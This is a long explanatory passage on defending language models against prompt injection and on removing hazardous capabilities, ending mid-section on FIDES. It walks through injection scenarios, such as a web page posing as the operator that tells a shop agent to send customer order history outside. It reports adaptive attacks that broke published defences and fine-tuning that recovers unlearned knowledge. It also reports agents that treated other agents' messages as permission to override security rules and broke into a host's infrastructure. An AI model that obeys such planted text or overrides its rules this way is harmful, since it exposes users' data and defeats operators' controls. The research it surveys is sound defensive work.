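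Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, and the developer asks for short answers. After the first two steps, the set contains every short answer that doesn't reveal the PIN. If the user asks for French, only the French answers remain. If the user asks for the PIN instead, no answer in the set satisfies the request, so the set doesn't change.

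The formula is precise, but someone still has to translate ordinary language into sets. If a user asks for the PIN in French and this is treated as one instruction, the request for French is discarded along with the request for the PIN. The formula also permits some prompt injections. If a web page tells the model to add a link to its summary, this doesn't conflict with the user's request for a summary, so the procedure would add the link. The default of ignoring untrusted data prevents this only if the model recognises the text as an instruction and does not act on it.

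Other researchers have tried longer rankings. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and treats violations near the top as more severe. It compares the ranking to the "no write up" rule in classical access control, which prevents a less trusted program from changing more trusted data. An operating system can enforce that rule by checking each write, but a language model has no separate write operation to check, because text from every level influences the same calculation.

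### Markers that outsiders cannot write

A model can rank instructions by source only if it can tell the sources apart. Chat systems usually mark the start of each message with delimiters, which an attacker may try to copy. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that reserves special tokens as delimiters. Before the model reads untrusted data, ordinary software removes every copy of these delimiters from it. The software repeats this until none remain, because deleting one delimiter can join two halves of another.

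The markers have no effect unless the model learns what they mean, so the researchers fine-tuned it on a standard set of tasks. They left at least half of the examples unchanged and added stray instructions to the data in the others, sometimes after a fake answer that made the original task look finished. They trained the model to do the original task and ignore any added instructions.

The defence almost eliminated handwritten attacks, but it worked less well against attacks that a computer had optimised for each task:

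| Attack | Llama, before and after | Mistral, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Forged answer with the real delimiters | 96%, then 0% | 96%, then 0% |
| Injection written by another language model | 97%, then 9% | 100%, then 36% |
| Injection optimised using the model's weights | 97%, then 58% | 99%, then 56% |

The quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same. The result in the first row depends partly on a guarantee, because the software removes the real delimiters from untrusted text. The other two results depend on what the model learned, because an attacker can write a persuasive instruction without delimiters.

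Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, identified a weakness in this kind of training. StruQ minimises the following loss, where *x* is an input containing an injection and *y* is the correct response:

L = −log p(y | x)

Training a model only on the correct response makes that response more likely but doesn't directly make the attacker's response less likely. If the probability of the correct response rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the probability of the attacker's response could still rise from 0.1 to 0.2. SecAlign instead trains the model on both responses, raising the probability of the correct one relative to the attacker's. Handwritten attacks against SecAlign all failed, and the success rates of optimised attacks were mostly below 10%, less than a quarter of the rate against StruQ. Meta later used an improved version in a larger open model, Meta SecAlign.

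### A label on every token

Delimiters mark only the beginning and end of a passage, so their influence may fade over a long document. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, put the source information on every token instead. Their method adds a second list of numbers to each token's embedding:

final embedding = token embedding + role embedding

The model has four role embeddings, one each for system text, user text, outside data and its own output. The software chooses which one to use based on where the text came from, and training sets the numbers in each embedding. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the four add 16,384 to the billions already in the model.

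A Llama model trained on ordinary data resisted 66.4% of familiar injections when it used role embeddings and 50.6% when it used only delimiters. Training on examples of attacks helped more, raising the delimiter model's resistance from 50.7% to 82.9% on attacks that differed from the training examples. Role embeddings raised it further to 90.3%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers only limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

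Zverev and colleagues tested the same method against ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data tokens. In their tests, the earlier method did not consistently improve the separation of instructions from data, and it improved results against indirect injections by at most 1–2%. They suggest that later layers of the network preserve a rotation better than an added list of numbers. The two studies used different models and training procedures, and in each the authors' own method did better, so an independent comparison would be useful.

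### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, or from general attack programs that nobody had adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, in which a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences and revised the attacks in response to the results. They used three kinds of automated search and a public competition with more than 500 participants. They assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail rather than how hard it would be to break.

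| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A second model that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
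| A hidden test that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every trial; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Meta SecAlign, for example, had allowed only 2% of the attacks in a fixed test for agents. Many of the attacks that defeated the trained models imitated system-level instructions, which a ranking by source should stop.

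The defences can't be ranked by these percentages, because the researchers used different tests for different defences. On a selected group of cases, the human participants collectively broke every defence, while the automated search broke 69%. Somebody in a large group succeeded each time, but a typical person might not.

Like Anderson on tiger teams, Nasr and colleagues don't accept failed attacks as proof of security, and they urge designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences. They also point out that research on image classifiers had already shown that training on a fixed set of attacks works poorly. Those classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers generated new attacks against them throughout training, and even then they resisted only the kinds of attack used in training.

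### Training with an attacker in the loop

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI applied this approach to the instruction hierarchy. During training, a second model writes a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranking rule. It tests the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed limit. GPT-5-Mini then trains on the final message, so the attacks adapt as the model improves.

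The researchers chose rules that a short program can check, such as "include the word *kiwi*" or "never output this PIN". These rules define the intended behaviour exactly, which avoids the problem of the missing specification. The researchers hope that a model trained on simple rules will also follow rules that no program can check.

The results partly support this. Average robustness across 16 tests, some unlike the training tasks, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, the defence's success rate rose from 44% to 100%, but the set was fixed. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, it rose only from 88% to 91%. The score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

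The training had some drawbacks. GPT-5-Mini's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 71% of comparisons before training and 66% after. Refusing too much was a greater risk. When the researchers left out the examples that discourage unnecessary refusals, the average helpfulness score was 61% instead of 77%.

Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the model. The participants could revise their attacks, and those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and type of task. In the third row of the table, a second copy of the model checked each answer and could block it:

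| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which an attack succeeded | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After hierarchy training | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with the checker | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

People tried harder against the trained model and succeeded less often. But when the researchers trained an automated attacker against the model, the attacker's success rate started low and kept rising. The checker slowed the rise but didn't stop it.

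In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish a *goal*, such as summarising a paper, from a *constraint*, such as using three bullet points. They found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had no conflicts between two goals, so they made 9,544 examples of such conflicts. In one, the system message tells the model to put tags around the user's message, while the user tells it to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. To follow either instruction, the model must treat the other as data. A short program can calculate both the right answer and the wrong one.

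They measured the result with four sets of tests, including IHEval from 2025, which together cover formatting rules, access controls and injections in tool results:

conflict resistance = performance with a conflict / performance without one

A model that completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% when a lower-ranking instruction interferes has a resistance of 60/80 = 75%. Training on the new examples raised average resistance by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, with little change in performance on ordinary tasks. In one test, a model had to analyse a codebase whose instructions file contained an instruction to run an installation command. The original model tried to run the command, whereas the trained model summarised the code and asked first.

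Gains this large in 2026 suggest that earlier training hadn't covered important kinds of conflict, at least for small models. The study didn't test the newly trained models against attacks adapted to them, so it doesn't show whether they would resist the kind of attack that broke StruQ.

### A web page that claims to speak for the operator

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers customers' questions and can send e-mail. The operator's system message forbids sending customer details to outside addresses. A customer asks whether a pair of headphones has a two-year guarantee, so the agent fetches the manufacturer's page. Someone has added a paragraph to that page, written as if by the shop's operator, with a new policy and an instruction to send the customer's order history to an outside address.

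Under the chain of command, the paragraph has the lowest rank because it is part of a tool result, regardless of what it claims about its author. The software can also identify the text's source because it fetched the page. A filter like StruQ's can prevent the paragraph from using real delimiters to be mistaken for a new system message, and role embeddings or ASIDE can label every word as data.

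But the paragraph then passes through the same weights as the operator's rule. Training has made the model less likely to write the forbidden e-mail, but nothing in the calculation rules it out, so an attacker can keep changing the wording in search of a version that works. A processor, by comparison, blocks a level 3 program from performing an operation that requires level 0, whatever the program contains. The shop could get similar protection from a permission check in ordinary code that blocks e-mail to outside addresses, even when the model tries to send it.

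This kind of mistake has already contributed to a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chen and colleagues, citing OpenAI's account, explain that some agents had treated messages written by other agents, not by an outside attacker, as permission to override security rules in their system messages.

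The ranking is harder to apply when a user delegates authority. If the customer tells the agent to follow the manufacturer's steps for registering the guarantee, the agent can't do so while ignoring every instruction on the page. The model has to decide which steps are part of the registration and which someone added for another purpose. An operating system avoids this judgement by offering programs a fixed list of system calls, but the shop has no fixed list of what a customer might reasonably delegate.

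### The value of a more expensive attack

Defenders can reply that imperfect security measures are often useful. Chrome's sandbox doesn't stop every attacker, but it forces attackers to find more flaws. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument for the filters they defeated, because those filters can still block unsophisticated attacks. The experiment by Guo and colleagues gives some idea of how much harder hierarchy training makes an attack.

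If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The rates from that experiment would then give:

| Model | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini (1.5%) | 14% | 78% | Nearly 100% |
| After hierarchy training (0.4%) | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| After training, with the checker (0.2%) | 2% | 18% | 86% |

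Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures and some tasks are easier to attack than others. But the calculation still shows that a casual attacker who gives up after ten attempts will usually fail. Even 100 attempts against the trained model with the checker would all fail about four times in five. A persistent attacker who can automate the attempts will probably succeed against any of the three.

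The effort an attack takes also depends on how the attacker can practise. Someone who can use the same model privately may test hundreds of versions of a web page before publishing one, and the successful version may work on many customers' agents. A provider can make this harder by limiting suspicious accounts or updating the model, but it can't watch an attacker who practises on a model with public weights.

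Nasr and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack more expensive from those that make it infeasible. Breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can perform, whereas a defence that fails after 24 hours on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors only adds the expense of that computing time. Such a defence may be enough for a translation service, where a successful injection spoils one translation. It is much weaker protection for an agent that can read a company's mail, because the information the agent could reveal may be worth far more than a day of computing.

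## 2024–2026: removing capabilities from a model

A model that ranks its sources correctly may still be able to write an exploit, and an attacker who gets past the ranking can use that ability. An engineer can remove an ability from a program by deleting the code for it. Since 2024 researchers have tried to do something similar with language models, mostly to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer system.

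### Four operations on the weights

A model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. A developer who wants to keep some of that knowledge from users has four main options:

| Operation | What the developer does | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the finished model to decline certain requests | They change enough to make a refusal likely, and the knowledge stays |
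| Unlearning | Trains the finished model to do badly on one subject | Some of them change, often in only a few layers |
| Data filtering | Removes documents on the subject before pretraining | They start out random and never adjust to the missing text |
| Distillation after unlearning | Trains a new network to imitate the unlearned model | The new network starts with random weights, and the developer discards the old ones |

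Refusal training is like a check in front of a function that is still in the program. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a jailbreak or some fine-tuning can bring the knowledge out. Bowen and colleagues, for example, did this by fine-tuning GPT-4o.

Filtering is more like never writing the function. Distillation resembles writing a new program by watching the old one run, so a function nobody could trigger never gets into the new version. Unlearning is harder to classify because its designers meant it as a kind of deletion, but other researchers had to run experiments to find out how much knowledge it left behind.

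### WMDP and RMU

Researchers needed a public test of hazardous knowledge to compare unlearning methods. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provided one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security (3,668 in the conference version) and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as an earlier step towards it or one component of an attack. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much, but a high score is less conclusive because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

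The same paper introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As text passes through a model's layers, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, known as its *activations*. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text and normal ones for everything else. It does this by minimising a loss with two parts:

L_forget = average of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens *t* of hazardous text

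L_retain = average of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖² over the tokens *t* of harmless text

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

M_new and M_old are the activations of the changed and the original model at one chosen layer. The vector *u* has a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and *c* sets its length. L_forget pulls the activations for hazardous text towards this random vector, so later layers can't use them. L_retain keeps the activations for ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles, close to their original values. λ sets the balance between the two. Li and colleagues found that changing the weights in three layers was enough.

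They tried RMU on three open models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on any of these tests.

| Model | WMDP, biology | WMDP, computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7, then 31.2 | 44.0, then 28.2 | 58.1, then 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3, then 30.7 | 49.7, then 29.0 | 72.6, then 70.6 |
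| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8, then 34.0 | 52.0, then 30.8 | 68.2, then 67.1 |

Scores on the hazardous questions fell almost to chance, and general knowledge hardly changed. A simple classifier used to look for the missing answers in the model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated jailbreak got an answer from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. The jailbreak test used just one question from each subject.

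Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their models' weights private. Such a company could let a customer fine-tune a model, then apply RMU before deploying it. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU doesn't stop people from retraining an open model, and that a method which changes three layers may hide knowledge more than it removes it.

### Recovery tests

Several groups tested this possibility in 2024, including Lynch and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues, and Deeb and Roger. Lee and colleagues cite the first two groups' work as part of the evidence that a few steps of fine-tuning can restore supposedly unlearned abilities. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for the best unlearning methods of the time. Later work found that even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks could undo unlearning.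 A company that adapts an unlearned model to its own documents might therefore restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

An informal research note from 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, examined one of the models released by Li and colleagues. It describes RMU as working mainly by adding "junk" to the model's activations whenever the subject is hazardous. When the researchers cancelled this effect, without retraining the model on the subject, the model regained about 71% of the score it had lost in biology and 45% in computer security. If the losses were those in the table above, the biology score would have risen from 31% to about 54%. The rest of the loss remained, so RMU had also done some deeper damage. One of RMU's developers replied that the RMU paper had focused on attackers without access to the weights, and wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust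 kind of refusal.

One explanation for the quick recovery is that NPO, another common unlearning method, leaves the weights in a narrow valley of the loss function, where a small push in any of several directions can undo the training (*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey). Researchers have responded with methods designed to reach broader valleys.

More recent methods do better, at least against weak attacks. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) tests a new way of updating the weights during unlearning. The researchers had models unlearn 10% of a dataset, fine-tuned them on a tenth of the unlearned material, and measured how easily they could then complete an answer from its opening words. The new update made the content harder to recover with every unlearning method they tried. Combined with NPO, it kept the model close to one that had never seen the material. An attacker with more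 of the material might still recover more.

### Same answers, different weights

Fine-tuning on a subject can teach it to the model, so a recovered score doesn't prove that the knowledge survived unlearning. Researchers need to compare the unlearned model with an *oracle*, a model that never saw the material. If the unlearned model learns the subject much faster than the oracle, it must have kept something useful.

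Lee and colleagues made this comparison with small models of 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model appeared from its outputs to have lost its ability in Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it.

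They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the same oracle. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The two imitators had learned from the same outputs, so the difference came from their starting weights. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, showed the same pattern.

This suggested distilling a model after unlearning. *Distillation* trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. If the teacher has gone through unlearning, the student copies its poor performance on the unwanted subject but not the weights that hid the old knowledge. In some of the tests by Lee and colleagues, these students relearned the subject almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

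A poor teacher produces a worse student. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the unwanted operations. Another method left the teacher with 80% and 1.3%, and the student trained from that teacher resisted relearning better.

Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. They set the student's starting weights as follows:

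θ_start = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

Here θ_unlearned stands for the weights after unlearning and *N* for random noise. With α = 0 the student starts as a copy of the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it starts as a random network. More damage makes relearning slower, but repair then takes more compute. At its strongest setting, the method made the model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

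The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. On Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed relearning of WMDP knowledge, but the average MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and some competing methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as it was originally trained on.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

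Filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge by keeping the documents away from the model in the first place. The obstacle is finding them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this in two stages:

1. A program searches every document for about 6,000 terms that seldom appear outside the target subject (the number comes from EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* web summary). Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this stage.
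2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and removes those that it classifies as belonging to the subject. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught.

They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but they scored no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

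The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times longer than models with the best protections added after pretraining. One of those protections was *circuit breaking*, which, like the related method RMU, redirects the model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

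O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that this is enough. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would need scarcer expertise. But they also say that the cost and effectiveness of such a collection are poorly understood.

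At Anthropic, filtering had a more modest effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a reduction of 33%, because the model had started 8.7 points above chance and ended 5.8 points above it:

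(8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

The model had little knowledge to begin with, so the experiment had little to remove. General test scores didn't fall significantly at the chosen setting. The team left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

The Anthropic study also shows that filters are hard to check. The classifier that scored best on artificial examples slightly worsened the results when the team added it as a second stage for real training data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that a written definition of harm misses distinctions a classifier can learn from examples.

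In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less loss of other abilities. The effect grew with model size, and for the largest model, filtering was equivalent to a 7,000-fold slowdown in learning medicine, measured in computing power. If the trend continues in much larger models, filtering may become more useful as models improve, whereas Go programs and image classifiers did not reliably become more robust as their abilities improved.

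Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to misuse. They suspect that a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to answer a technical question, but can be rude or compliant without such facts.

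Developers also filter for other reasons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for sexual content and personal data and says that filters for individual harms will come later.

### Absence that nobody can inspect

A developer can't search a model's weights for a fact the way an engineer searches a binary, so the only way to check for it is to test the model. Such a test can be misleading, as in the English-and-Korean experiment, where the bilingual model gave almost the same answers as one that had never learned Korean.

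High test scores can also come from good guessing rather than knowledge. A program that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Even so, they were surprised by the results when they added false documents about biology to the training data, hoping to make the missing facts harder to learn, and the filtered models' scores often rose. False documents can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the models had become better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

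The most informative test is to retrain the model on the missing subject and compare it with an oracle, a second model trained without that material. Few developers can afford to train an oracle at full scale. Even with an oracle, a better attack might restore the knowledge faster than the retraining used in the test.

Filtering has an advantage here because the developer can inspect the data. If a document isn't in the collection, the model wasn't trained on it. But a search finds only documents that someone knows how to describe, and a classifier misses some documents it should remove and removes others it should keep.

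### Knowledge that can grow back

If a function is deleted from a program, the remaining functions can't recreate it, although an attacker may be able to assemble part of its effect from gadgets. Knowledge is more connected, and Li and colleagues relied on this when they wrote questions about subjects close to the dangerous ones. They found that unlearning those subjects also reduced scores on a private set of more hazardous questions.

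The same connections may help a model recover lost capabilities. Developers deliberately keep general biology and programming because users need them, and this leaves the model with less to learn. In the experiments so far, the attacker supplied the rest by fine-tuning. A model that can reason at length might work out some of the missing material from general principles, without further training. The multiple-choice tests of O'Brien and colleagues don't measure this, and their models were too small to provide much evidence about it.

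### Facts supplied in the prompt

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of restoring it to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one twice, once alone and once with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, even though they had never learned the facts in training.

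*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, draws the same lesson for models with search tools, which can fetch the missing text themselves. An attacker can't restore a deleted feature on a conventional server by typing its source code into a form, unless the server contains what Howard and colleagues called an eval function, such as a scripting engine. A language model will use almost any information it can read, so deleting facts from its weights doesn't remove its ability to apply them once it reads them.

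Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt contained hazardous text, because it also disrupted the model's use of that text. Combining the two protected against the widest range of attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues add that if a person can find the documents with a search tool, a model that only repeats them poses little extra danger. The danger is greater when the documents are hard to understand and the model can explain them. Withholding the search tool also reduces this risk, but that controls the system around the model.

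### Costs to legitimate users

Removing a subject from a model also removes it for people with good reasons to ask about it. After RMU, the Zephyr model still answered questions on college biology and computer science, but its scores in introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology.

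The word search in *Deep Ignorance* gives some idea of how much harmless text a crude filter can remove. In the smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training, the word search flagged 9.36% of documents for containing enough of its terms. The classifier judged that only 4.96% of all documents belonged to the target subject. By its judgement, almost half of the flagged documents were safe to keep.

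Computer security is the hardest case, because defenders and attackers use many of the same skills. In the longer version of WMDP, 1,090 of the 2,225 security questions concern reading machine code, reviewing functions or analysing network traffic. Attackers do this to find a way in, and defenders do it to find the flaw first or to work out what an intruder did. Kurmus and colleagues could remove a network protocol from a server that didn't use it, but there is no similar way to separate out the part of code review that only attackers need. Li and colleagues accept that unlearning security knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

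They propose keeping two models, an unlearned one for the public and a complete one for customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement for companies that keep their weights private. The company would filter the training data, then let approved users connect the model to a database of the missing documents. A filtered model can still use the missing information when it is supplied, and this weakness would let an administrator restore the capability for particular people. Neither arrangement works once a developer has published the weights of a complete model, because nobody can recall the copies.

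### The attackers each operation can stop

The four operations protect against different people:

| Operation | Attacker who can only write prompts | Attacker who can fine-tune the model | Attacker who supplies the missing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Jailbreaks often work | A little training removes the refusals | Has no need to, because the model knows the facts |
| Unlearning | Did well in limited tests | Usually recovers much of the knowledge | Circuit breaking helps until the attacker also fine-tunes |
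| Distillation after unlearning | Depends on the unlearned teacher | Much slower, with the best evidence from small models | Lee and colleagues did not test this |
| Data filtering | Finds little to extract | Resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | Succeeds |

Filtering the training data comes closest to deleting a capability, and distillation after unlearning is the best substitute for a developer who has already trained a model on the material. Both are most useful against someone who has the weights but lacks good documents on the subject, or the expertise to collect them. Many people who might download an open model fit this description, and the developer can't monitor their requests or close their accounts. Neither method offers much protection against a well-funded group that already has the documents and wants a capable model to help apply them.

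Li and colleagues intended unlearning to make jailbreaks less useful. It may be enough for that if a company keeps its weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, but not if someone steals the weights.

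## 2025–2026: enforcing limits outside the model

Unlearning can remove a subject from a model's weights, but an e-mail assistant must still be able to send e-mail, and an attacker who deceives the assistant can use that ability. Training a model to rank its sources makes deception less likely but does not rule it out. Some designers have therefore followed the example of browsers by assuming that an attack on the model will sometimes succeed and using ordinary software to limit what the attacker gains.

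### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. The *privileged* model reads the user's request and can use tools. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them and stores the results.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail. The privileged model outputs commands for the controller to fetch the message and store it as VAR1, have the quarantined model summarise VAR1 and store the summary as VAR2, and display VAR2. The privileged model handles only the variable names, so an instruction hidden in the e-mail never enters its context window. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it has no tool for deleting or sending messages.

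Willison allowed one exception, which is that if the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. He still called his solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also leaves the user exposed, since a summary could include instructions to paste a block of encoded private data into a website.

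### One request through CaMeL

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified a gap in this design and built a system called CaMeL to close it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the gap with a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's e-mail address. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, so anyone who can edit them may be able to make it return a different address. The assistant then uses the correct tool and document but sends the document to the attacker.

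CaMeL would handle the same request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the name and the address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An *interpreter*, ordinary software that runs the program step by step, fetches the notes and records their source.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a document name and an address. The interpreter records that both came from the notes.
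4. The interpreter fetches the document and records who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their records to a *policy*, a small function that allows or refuses the call. If the policy accepts only trusted recipients, the attacker's address fails, and the system can block the message or ask the user.

The privileged model finishes the plan before any untrusted text arrives, much as a database parses a parameterised query before it receives the values. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs that, in simplified agents of this kind, an injection can't add a call to the plan.

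An attacker can still change values in ways the policy permits. For example, by altering a document name, an attacker could make CaMeL send Bob the wrong document, if Bob has permission to read it.

### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL's records can miss information that leaks through which branch of a plan runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example in which a customer's bank balance is secret. A program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false in a branch that runs only if the balance is low. CaMeL marks "rich" as secret only if that second assignment runs. If the balance is high, it doesn't run, so "rich" keeps its public label and the program can send an e-mail that depends on it. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request, so an outsider can't write it directly, but the model might produce something similar by accident.

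Garby and colleagues found another leak outside the part of CaMeL that tracks data. When a policy blocks a step, an ordinary loop lets the system try again. Whether the policy blocks a step can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can cause repeated attempts could learn the secret one bit at a time.

A policy also checks only one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) gives the example of a security team's rule that an agent must resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. No single call breaks this rule. The paper's extension translates the plan into a state machine and checks every path through it before any tool runs. It simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

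Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, acknowledges this burden and the risk of user fatigue. People who have to approve too many actions start approving them without reading them, and one careless approval is enough for an attacker.

### Labels on everything an agent reads

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses its next step after each result. FIDES labels every piece of data with the people who may read it and the people who could have written it. When the agent combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, the labels combine too:

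readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both. If a stranger could have written any part of a text, the whole text is untrusted. A policy can then block a bank transfer that depends on untrusted text, or an e-mail to someone who isn't allowed to read its contents.

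Anything in a language model's context window can influence its output, so one untrusted message would make all later output untrusted. FIDES prevents this by storing untrusted results in variables outside the context window, as Willison proposed. A quarantined model can answer questions about a variable, and the system can restrict the answer to yes or no, because a free-text answer could contain a new injection. If the question is whether an e-mail requests a meeting, an attacker who wrote the e-mail can influence the plan only by changing that yes or no.

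Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with 36 goals for attackers. The figures for completed tasks are percentages without an attack, and the average gives each setting equal weight:

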